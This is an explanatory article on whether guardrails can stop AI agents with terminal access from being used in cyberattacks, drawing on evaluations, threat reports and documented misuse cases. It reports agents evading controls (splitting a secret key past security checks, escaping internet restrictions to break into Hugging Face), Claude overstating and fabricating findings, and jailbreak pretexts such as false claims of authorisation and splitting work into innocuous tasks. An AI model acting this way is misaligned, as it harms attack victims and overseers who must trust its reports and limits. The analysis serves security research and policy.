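# Can guardrails alone stop AI models with terminal access from being used for cyberattacks?

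## What is the argument that guardrails cannot prevent misuse?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a vast amount of text, to reply to text with text of its own. The best-known examples, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, began as chatbots, but many models can now also operate a computer by writing and running programs, reading files and connecting to other machines. A company can use such a model to find weaknesses in its own network before a criminal does, but a criminal can use the same model to find those weaknesses and break in. Misuse here means deliberately using a model to help attack someone else's systems.

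Developers try to prevent misuse with guardrails, protections that act on what people ask a model and what it answers. These include alignment training, system prompts and safety classifiers. Alignment training shapes the model's behaviour, including which requests it refuses. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the user's messages. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*, by the networking company Cisco's security research group Talos, uses "guardrails" more narrowly, to mean only the mechanisms that work while someone is using the model, and treats alignment training as separate.

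A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its guardrails. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful tasks. Users have long found new jailbreaks, and companies have patched them (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Some security specialists conclude from this that guardrails cannot prevent misuse, especially when the model can run commands. Their central point is sound, but people often draw stronger conclusions from it than it supports.

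### What a terminal adds to a chatbot

A shop owner might ask a model for help with a harmless task, such as finding out why the program that imports orders crashes every morning. In a chat window, the model can only give advice, for example to look at the error log or check whether a date has the wrong format. The owner has to do the checks, make sense of the results and report back.

Terminal access is the ability to run commands on a computer, and so use any program on it. A model with terminal access still produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that acts as a model plus a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes how the two work together in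 Codex, the company's coding agent, and the crashing program can follow the same path.

The owner types the request, and the harness puts it into a prompt with the standing instructions, a note on which folders and network connections are open to the agent, and a list of tools. One tool runs commands; it takes the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The model outputs a request, in a fixed format, to show the end of the error log. The harness runs that command and appends the output to the prompt. The log shows that the program stopped at a date it could not read.

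The harness then sends the whole prompt, now longer, back to the model. The model replies with a request to open the morning's order file, in which one supplier writes the day before the month. Further commands change a line of the program and run it again, and this time it finishes. When the model produces an ordinary message instead of a command, the loop ends and the owner reads what was wrong. Bolin notes that one such turn may contain hundreds of commands, and that its main product is often the changed files on the machine rather than the closing report.

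A model that runs in a loop like this, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing the next, is called an agent. The owner no longer has to carry out the model's advice, or have the skill to see why a first attempt failed, because the error message goes straight back to the model. Intruders also read logs, open files, run programs and look at the results. Security specialists call such abilities dual use because they serve both attackers and defenders. According to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026), the risk depends on what an attacker can get the model to do once the safeguards have failed. A jailbreak therefore matters more for an agent, which can act by itself, than for a chatbot, which produces forbidden text that someone still has to act on.

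### The argument, step by step

The case against guardrails runs as follows.

1. With enough effort, someone can jailbreak any model.
2. Capable models are so widely available that someone will make the effort.
3. A capable model with a terminal is enough for an attack, without purpose-built attack tools.
4. So some attackers will succeed.

Justin St-Maurice, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, said in Computerworld's *How ‘dark LLMs’ produce harmful outputs, despite guardrails* (May 2025) that "jailbreaks are not just likely, but inevitable." He argued that a language model matches patterns by probability and has no enforced rules. On this view, a jailbreak moves the model into a context that it does not classify as dangerous, rather than breaking into the model.

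Both testing and mathematical arguments suggest that guardrails can be jailbroken. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, has published a proof that no finite set of guardrails withstands every hostile prompt, which NIST summarises in *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* (June 2026). Quanta Magazine reported on a similar mathematical argument about models that rely on filters. However, tests of past systems do not establish that future ones will be vulnerable, and a proof that a successful prompt exists does not show how long it takes to find.

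Cisco Talos counted over 1.8 million models available on Hugging Face, a site that hosts them, though most are far weaker than the leading models. Many people are also willing to try getting around guardrails. *Dark LLMs* (2025), the paper on which St-Maurice was commenting, reported that a single online forum about jailbreaking ChatGPT had roughly 141,000 members. Joining shows curiosity more than criminal intent, but the argument that "someone" will misuse a model requires only a few members to be serious.

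Getting past guardrails may also take little effort. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* (October 2026) reports that Cisco Talos examined prompts from attackers' own machines and found that simply claiming to have permission was usually enough. Convective, a consultancy, builds guardrails for its clients, so it has an interest in the finding. Attackers who already work through a model are also not a representative sample of everyone who tries.

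The security engineer Rescorla (2026) defends the claim that a model and a terminal are enough to carry out cyberattacks in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. He expects existing general-purpose models to manage many new tasks without further improvement, once someone gives them the technical means and tells them what to do. He also cites research in which agents carried out attacks and found previously unknown flaws in software.

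But "a model with a terminal" covers a wide range of set-ups. When the AI Security Institute improved the harness (the software around the model) for one leading model, the model's score on a set of security tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The institute's best harness also reached a 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the text processing that an ordinary harness needed. The security technologist Bruce Schneier writes in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) that smaller, cheaper models can match the leading ones if the harness is sophisticated enough. An attacker may therefore need no special hacking programs and still gain a good deal from a well-made harness.

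The first two steps of the argument leave a gap. The first is that any jailbreak attempt will succeed with enough effort, but the second is only that somebody will make some effort, which may not be enough. If jailbreaking a well-defended model took more effort than any attacker could make, both claims could be true and the conclusion false. Vassilev hopes for this outcome. He told NIST that the aim is for finding new exploits to take more resources than attackers have.

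The usual reply is that attackers can use open-weight models. Anyone with enough hardware can run and alter these models because their developers publish the parameters. Rescorla points out that such a user can omit the filters and can undo the alignment training with little loss of ability. He argues that, at best, good guardrails on commercial models force well-funded attackers to supply their own computers and accept slightly worse results than the best models give. The argument therefore holds for any attack an open-weight model can carry out, but for attacks that only the strongest commercial models can carry out, it still depends on how hard those models are to jailbreak.

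### Three conclusions that people confuse

People who accept the argument draw conclusions of very different strength from it. Some conclude that misuse will sometimes occur, others that guardrails alone cannot keep misuse to an acceptable level, and a few that all attempts at control are futile. A speaker can shift from the weakest of these claims to the strongest within a paragraph.

With enough attempts, some misuse is almost certain even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If each of n attempts has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a million attempts a year and that each has a one in ten thousand chance of success. About a hundred would succeed, and at least one success would be practically certain. If better guardrails cut the chance of success tenfold, misuse would fall by about 90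 per cent, to about ten successes a year, but the probability of at least one would still be above 99.99 per cent.

Real attempts are not independent. One person who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with thousands of others, so successes may come in bursts until the developer fixes the flaw. This makes each discovery more serious, but knowing that some attackers will succeed is still not enough to estimate how many will.

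Whether guardrails alone can keep misuse to an acceptable level depends on facts that the four steps leave out. These are how many attacks get through, how much damage they do, and how much uplift the model provides, meaning what attackers can do with it beyond what other available tools already allow. The answer also depends on a standard for what is acceptable, since a society may tolerate a thousand additional fraudulent emails but not one attack that shuts down a hospital.

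The evidence for this argument is mixed. The AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one and more than seven hours for the other. However, both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against unusually well, and the institute found jailbreaks much more easily in most other fields. It concludes that safeguards will not stop all misuse but can delay when dangerous abilities become easily and widely available, giving defenders time to prepare.

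Rescorla, who is less hopeful, calls guardrails "modestly effective" on models that a company hosts and thinks it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. But that conclusion is about users with skill or money. It leaves open how much misuse by everyone else guardrails stop, which also affects the overall level of misuse.

The claim that all control is futile needs much more support than the earlier steps of the argument. Schneier makes it in a Foreign Policy essay that calls restricted access, export controls, blocked queries, kill switches and pauses in research all futile. Proving the claim would require showing that every one of these measures fails, and a jailbreak is evidence only about blocked queries. It is also possible to accept the earlier steps without concluding that all control is futile. Rescorla accepts them and recommends work on the consequences of misuse, beginning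 with the software of hospitals, power and water systems. Vassilev proves that some prompt will always get through, and recommends constantly searching for new jailbreaks, making continual repairs and preparing to recover quickly. Schneier wants defenders to have the most capable models. He thinks it is futile to try to keep the models' abilities from attackers, which leaves room for measures that make attacks less damaging.

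### Harm that a user intends and harm that nobody asked for

The argument so far concerns people who want to do harm, but agents also cause harm that their users never requested, and the two are often discussed together. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents with autonomous agents since 2022, including deleted databases and intrusions. The article also describes an OpenAI agent that published a secret access key while trying to obtain another team's work, and split the key into pieces to get it past security controls.

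The best-known case dates from July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had got around the controls that kept them off the internet and had broken into systems at Hugging Face, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* (2026). The test measured how well the models could turn software flaws into working attacks, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

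Schneier bases his argument that guardrails are futile on this incident. It is strong evidence that models with the right access can break into a real company, but weak evidence that guardrails fail against malicious users, because nobody had to jailbreak the models. By Schneier's own account in Foreign Policy, OpenAI was running them without the safety filters that would have stopped offensive actions. The market research firm IDC warns, in ITWeb's article, that every model can find its way around controls within its own context. This is easily confused with the claim that someone can jailbreak any model, but it concerns an agent that evades its limits by itself, with no attacker involved.

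Rescorla traces both misuse and the harm agents cause while carrying out legitimate requests to the unpredictability of systems that learn their behaviour from training. Rescorla also notes that people often, though not always, class harm without malice as a "safety" problem and harm with malice as a "security" problem. The two still need different remedies, because a guardrail against misuse has to recognise a bad request, which is absent when an agent causes harm while carrying out a legitimate one.

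Prompt injection falls between the two. An outsider hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act against its user. The outsider intends harm, but the user's request is innocent.

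## How have attackers used these models so far?

By the summer of 2025, at least one criminal was using Claude Code, an agent Anthropic sells to programmers, to carry out large parts of a series of break-ins. The criminal used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and demanded money for not publishing the data. Some of the demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) reports that Claude surveyed networks, collected login details, helped to get into systems and picked out which data to steal. Claude also used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand.

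Claude may have refused some requests, but it did enough for the campaign to reach 17 organisations. After discovering the operation, Anthropic banned the accounts and built a classifier to look for similar activity. The same report describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling ransomware written with AI (ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays).

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

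In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an operation that relied on Claude more heavily, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into "a handful" of them.

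The attackers built a harness around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude at once. After a person entered a target, Claude surveyed the target's network, looked for weak points, wrote code to exploit them and reported its findings. Once a person approved, Claude broke in, tried stolen login details on other systems and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator took five to twenty minutes to decide what to keep.

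Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this sort of work, so the attackers had to persuade it. They said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. The harness also split up the work, so each job looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic does not say how many requests Claude refused.

At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, and this sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent the next ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the affected organisations. The guardrails had failed to identify the individual requests as part of an attack, and account monitoring detected it only after the attackers had got into several networks.

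Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated them. For example, it reported obtaining login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. People had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The attackers mostly used common open-source security programs and focused their effort on connecting them to Claude.

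### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity, but does not explain how it weighed different kinds of work. An agent can make a thousand routine checks of a network in the time a person takes to make one decision. The campaign depended on building the harness, choosing the targets and approving each break-in, but these tasks would add little to a count of requests.

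Outside specialists also objected that they could check little of what Anthropic reported. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without evidence that others could verify. Anthropic published a description of each phase, a diagram of the harness and the two timetables above, but not the attackers' prompts, the victims' names or any technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attackers used. Security companies routinely share such indicators so that others can search their networks for the same intruder. Without them, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of who the attackers were and how much they achieved. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it ends its account by urging security teams to use AI for defence.

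Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things nobody else could, when ordinary users so often got refusals and nonsense.

Investigators with no connection to Anthropic have since recovered records of other attackers using Claude and competing models for much the same work, often after giving the models much the same excuse. These records make it easier to believe that a state-sponsored group could do it too, but they don't confirm the figure of 80 to 90 per cent or that the group worked for China.

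### What attackers typed, and what models refused

The best of these records come from careless attackers. Coding agents log what their users type, and some criminals left these logs publicly accessible online. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a study of logs it had collected from machines running Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Cursor, a coding program that can use several companies' models. Most of the attackers were using closed models, which run only on their developers' computers, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos describes its sample only as "a significant corpus" and reports individual cases rather than rates.

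Talos found that simple claims of permission were usually enough to get a model's help. Some attackers said that they owned the equipment. Others presented the work as a hacking contest or as a search for flaws that a company had offered to pay for, or split a suspicious job across several sessions. Talos saw this with every model and platform in its sample.

The models refused some requests, but the refusals often made little difference. One person with little understanding of programming claimed to be testing a home network and asked for software that floods a target with traffic until it stops working, and the model wrote it. Later in the conversation, the person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, presumably other people's, and meant to use them for the flood. The model then repeatedly refused to improve the software, but the person already had a basic version.

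A Spanish-speaking attacker wanted to break into small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram and steal cryptocurrency from their users. The first model the attacker tried refused. After spending a long time trying to change its answer, the attacker switched to an "uncensored" model, one without the usual refusals, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the agent copied an application's entire database, with details of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets.

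In a third case, a man sending mass email asked the model whether his plan was legal. The model told him that it came close to phishing, which uses messages that appear to come from someone the recipient trusts to trick them. He replied that the recipients had once been users of his website. The model accepted this unverified claim, withdrew its objection and made up an explanation for the evidence against him. Talos traced the website's history and concluded that the claim was false.

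In some of the logs, a few people who seemed to be novices asked the model to test companies' systems for flaws, and it often required proof of permission before continuing. One of them complained repeatedly about poor results. These may have been real successes for the guardrails, although Talos could not tell whether the people were criminals or clumsy beginners doing legitimate security research.

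Hephaestus, at the other extreme, was a set of agents that its operators used in several campaigns over a number of months to carry out a series of break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia. The operators gave each agent a narrow job and described it in neutral words, so that no single agent's instructions revealed the overall purpose. Talos found little or no sign that any model had refused.

An attacker's use of AI does not prove that AI carried out the attack. Talos examined an operation that mined cryptocurrency on other people's hijacked computers, with up to 582 connected at once. The operator constantly used AI to manage servers, but none of the recovered conversations directly linked the AI to the mining software.

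OpenAnalysis, another group of security researchers, recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server that an attacker had used in real break-ins. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports that the attacker got Claude and Codex to do the work by presenting it as authorised testing, a pretext that had worked earlier for GTG-1002.

### Anthropic's cases from 2026

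Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September 2026, covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) called it the company's most detailed account of misuse so far. This time the report includes technical indicators for several of the attackers. The table summarizes the five main cyber cases.

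| Attacker | Organisations targeted | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian-speaking spies | More than 20, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Ran phishing campaigns, rewrote malicious software that security products had detected, sorted stolen data | Chose each target and adjusted the automated routines |
| GTG-50014, suspected associates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Several companies and, through one supplier, about 200 of its customers | Searched for login details, explored networks, extracted data | Set general goals and demanded payment |
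| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 | Looked for unknown flaws in security products, surveyed foreign government networks | Stepped in for the actual intrusions, with Claude assisting |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days, after earlier attacks on hotel booking and financial firms | Probed targets and retested possible ways in | Defined what to attack and sought payment |
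| GTG-50029, a single French-speaking activist | 42, with access to at least 14 | Helped write new attack code and managed other agents | Chose political targets and published personal data |

Some of these operations were very fast. One ShinyHunters associate went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another, with agents doing nearly all the work, collected login data for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. The Russian-speaking spies set up agents to check whether security products detected their malicious software. When a product did, the agents rewrote the software until it was no longer detected. This took away much of the time defenders normally gain by identifying an attacker's tools.

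People still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from it. Anthropic also warns against treating an AI's autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases. The attackers mostly got in by familiar routes, including stolen passwords, phishing and outdated systems, but AI let them do it with less work.

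Anthropic banned accounts linked to the attackers and, where appropriate, passed information to the authorities and other companies. But some attackers used stolen API keys instead of their own accounts. These codes identify a customer's software to Anthropic, so the attacker's traffic appears to come from a legitimate customer, who also gets the bill. The French-speaking activist worked entirely on stolen keys for a month, and a ShinyHunters associate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), thieves of AI access have run up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and as much as $1 million before anyone stopped them.

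The case descriptions include no figures for what Claude refused. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and points to their additional safeguards. Better guardrails may have kept attackers away, but the finding could also reflect how long each model had been available, who could use it, or misuse that Anthropic failed to notice. At least one attacker, GTG-50020, wanted the newest models enough to try more than a dozen ways of reaching a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. All of the attempts failed.

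Anthropic concludes from these cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. A month earlier, Talos came close to the opposite conclusion. In its logs, unskilled people produced malicious software that worked to some extent but could not repair or improve it, while skilled people built things that surprised the researchers. Anthropic's cases do not settle the question, because one of the undergraduates had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking, and so was hardly a novice. The cases do support the narrower claim that one person or a small group can now handle an amount of work that used to take a team.

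### From August to December 2026

In May, Google described an attacker who had used AI to help find a flaw and write the code to exploit it. The attacker had planned to use the code widely, but Google believes it may have prevented this by discovering the code first. In August, attackers broke into copies of PaperCut, a program that manages office printing, at hundreds of organisations. They had used language models to test known flaws and draw up lists of targets, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*.

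The September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers took over part of a company's cloud system and used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details. The whole operation took less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* noted at the time that Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack. According to SecurityBrief US, Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind several of the campaigns it found, stopping them.

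In October the security company TrendAI described an operation that used CyberStrikeAI, a system of 44 agents. The agents searched for weaknesses in at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, and wrote a report on each in the same format. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) presented this as automated hacking, but the figure of 19 counts organisations the system examined, not ones it broke into. TrendAI did not identify the models, as NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* points out, so nobody outside the operation can tell which guardrails, if any, it faced.

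In November, Google reported that its analysts had found an unprotected server holding stolen data and a system they named exploit_agent. When the maker of a popular web application announced a security update, the system compared the old and new code to identify the flaw being fixed. It then wrote and launched an attack on that flaw without waiting for a person. Its operator, who left comments in Russian, seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The system used leading commercial models and models running on the operator's own machines.

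Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an operation with no human involved at any stage. The Google statement he quotes covers only finding and exploiting a flaw. It leaves open who chose the targets and what happened after the break-in, a stage for which the server held separate scripts. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google also did not say how many victims there were or show that an attack written by the system had produced the stolen data. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee did tell Information Age that the attackers had automated the work up to and including unauthorised access to organisations. But the system targeted flaws that already had patches, so anyone who installed updates promptly was much safer.

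That same month the FBI issued a warning about ARTEX, an open-source system of agents for testing security. Criminals had been using it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, technology and other sectors. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the bureau said that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. Google's analysts add that such systems are easier to catch for now, because they sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces.

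The most recent case, from December, again involves CyberStrikeAI, which Microsoft linked to a break-in at an internet provider. The intruder accessed subscriber records and planted web shells (small scripts for controlling a server remotely) on three servers within 13 minutes. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) calls the attack AI-assisted, a more modest description than Google gave of exploit_agent. Unlike TrendAI's account of the Japanese targets, however, this case includes a confirmed break-in.

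### Attempts that nobody counts

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which the attackers used AI or probably did. It lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 so far. AI assisted a person in most of the 289 attacks and ran the attack by itself in 25. The compilers grade about half the cases as confirmed. Only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers, and the model is unnamed in 170. The compilers stress that they count only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, so part of the rise since 2025 may reflect how many companies now look for and publish such cases.

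Each source covers only some attacks. Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude, and it says it chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and new rather than typical. A provider also cannot report misuse it does not detect. Talos and OpenAnalysis avoid this problem by using logs from the attackers' side, but they could find logs only from attackers who made mistakes. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer and secures it properly will appear in neither kind of source, so the true number of attacks is probably higher than these sources show.

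The more serious gap for judging guardrails is that the attempts they stop are rarely reported. If a model refuses and the person gives up, there is no victim and no investigation. Ten known break-ins could mean that guardrails stopped half of twenty attempts or 99.95 per cent of twenty thousand, and we can't tell from the documented cases which is closer.

Providers could publish how many requests their models refuse, but that would not settle the question either. Many refused requests come from people with harmless purposes, and one determined attacker can account for dozens of refusals. A refusal also does not always prevent an attack. The first model repeatedly refused to help the attacker who targeted Telegram's users, and each refusal would be counted as a success even though the second model did the work.

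## Do attackers need special tools, or is a strong model enough?

Someone who attacks a network with AI draws on a model, a harness, conventional hacking programs, human skill and a computing budget. The one that limits attackers most is the one that would help them most if it improved while the others stayed the same. Guardrails restrict only the model. If a good harness could make any decent model dangerous, guardrails on the strongest models would achieve little.

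Attackers rarely lack conventional hacking programs. Many are free, and the espionage group GTG-1002 relied mostly on common open-source ones. But these programs do little without direction. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested Caldera, a free program with over 1,000 actions and no language model, against ten simulated networks. Caldera largely failed, even with its most exhaustive strategy.

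### The same harness with stronger models

The best evidence that the model matters most comes from The Last Ones, a simulated company network that the AI Security Institute (AISI) built. It has about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

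*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested an agent in a standard loop of reasoning and acting. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The agent's terminal already had the programs that come with Kali Linux, a free operating system for security testing, and some additional security tools. These include hacking programs, but an attacker could get all of them without much trouble.

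Since the harness was simple, most of the difference between scores probably comes from the models. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never completed it. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

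Stronger models also do better against real products. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave models 226 challenges that used current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database program that it wrote working code to exploit. On a separate set of multi-stage attacks, Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for Sol.

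*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models can do without an elaborate harness, at least on easy tasks. The researchers tested a plain agent on a popular set of high-school-level hacking puzzles. They added some ordinary tools, tried different ways of prompting and allowed several attempts at each puzzle. The agent solved 95 per cent, while earlier teams had reported 29 and 72 per cent. However, many of the puzzles took it only one or two turns, and a harness adds little to a task that short.

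### The same model with better harnesses

A harness matters more in a long attack, where the agent must remember what it has found and keep to a plan. Singer and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. With the best of the simpler systems they tried, in which the model wrote its own commands, it captured something valuable in only 3 of the networks. With their own system, Incalmo, it succeeded in 37. The successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each.

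In Incalmo, the model only chooses the next task in broad terms. Specialist programs that contain no AI carry it out, and other programs keep track of what the attacker has learned and which machines it controls. With this help, small models succeeded on nine of the ten networks used in a comparison, while larger models in the simpler system succeeded on two. When Singer and colleagues replaced the broad tasks with a list of 19 low-level actions, none of the ten models they tried succeeded on any network.

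These results show that a harness can make up for a weak model. But Incalmo is a purpose-built attack tool, which attackers no longer need according to the argument against guardrails. It supplies much of the necessary expertise, including a library of known flaws and the code to exploit them. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to do the work of all the specialist programs as well as the planning, it failed in all three networks tested.

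Incalmo also failed outside its simulated networks. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried it on a university's real network of about 8,000 machines, where it stalled early and found nothing. They blame its rigid sequence of tasks.

The same study compared several other harnesses with ten security professionals, who each had up to ten hours to look for flaws. The researchers scored each flaw by its severity and how hard it was to find and exploit. Their own harness, ARTEMIS, uses a supervising agent that divides the work among other agents and writes each one's instructions. ARTEMIS also checks their findings and regularly summarises its progress, so it can keep working for hours. Codex, by contrast, stopped after less than 20 minutes.

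| Harness | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 19.4 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 38.6 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 53.2 |
| ARTEMIS | Claude Sonnet 4, supervised by several models | 95.2 |
| None (human professionals) | None | 25.4 to 111.4 |

With GPT-5, replacing the CyAgent harness with ARTEMIS nearly tripled the score. Changing the models inside ARTEMIS added another 42 points, enough to beat nine of the ten professionals. The two models had scored about the same in CyAgent, which suggests a poor harness can hide the difference between a stronger model and a weaker one. These comparisons are rough, because the samples were too small for statistical tests and the best version of ARTEMIS also used a mixture of models as its supervisor.

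ARTEMIS hardly helped on Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking puzzles. GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent of them with ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They explain that ARTEMIS improves planning and organisation but adds no security knowledge.

The harness also affected whether the models refused. Claude Code and another system, MAPTA, refused the university task outright, while ARTEMIS met no refusals with the same models. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS's design and prompts prevented the refusals, so a harness can weaken guardrails as well as improve performance.

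Help designed for one model may not work for the next. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task that required finding a piece of information and using it later. A hint about the services on the network raised the share of runs in which Gemini 2.5 Flash found the information from 65.5 to 95.4 per cent, but lowered it for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. This result comes from one hint on one task, but it suggests that attackers can't assume a tuned harness will keep its advantage when a new model comes out.

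### What AISLE gave its small models

Schneier's claim that a good harness lets small models match the leading ones rests largely on work by AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, and it restricted access to the model. AISLE then tested much smaller models on some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE founder Fort, reports that all eight models tested recognised the best-known flaw, a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system. Fort concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model. AISLE builds such systems, so he has an interest in that conclusion.

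AISLE gave the small models a good deal of help. It picked out the faulty function, explained where its data came from and asked whether it was secure, whereas Mythos had found the flaw without anyone pointing to it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection. Fort himself calls the small models' results an upper limit on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search, but he argues that a well-designed harness would narrow the search in the same way.

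After a reader's challenge, AISLE also showed the models the repaired version of the function. Only one of seven correctly called it safe every time, and four never did. A model that reports a flaw in both versions has not shown that it can tell faulty code from sound code. The models also only answered questions and had no tools or way to run anything. They suggested how an attacker might exploit the flaw, but nobody tested whether those methods worked.

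AISLE's second experiment was a better test because nobody selected the code in advance. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that passes every file in a program to a cheap model. The model writes notes on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its findings several times. Five of six models found the FreeBSD flaw in at least two of three attempts when given the whole file that contained it. The scanner then went through about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code and produced hundreds of possible flaws. AISLE's staff reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants, and several were real. All the model use in the project, including a scan of a second operating system, cost less than $100.

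AISLE had tuned the scanner to look for one family of programming errors, and Fort expects it would miss many of the flaws the company's full system found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The scanner only looks for flaws, and Fort accepts in his first article that building working attacks may depend more on the strongest models.

In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort later counted three published FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle. That is a respectable result for AISLE but weak evidence about small models, because the company's main system has used a range of models, including Anthropic's.

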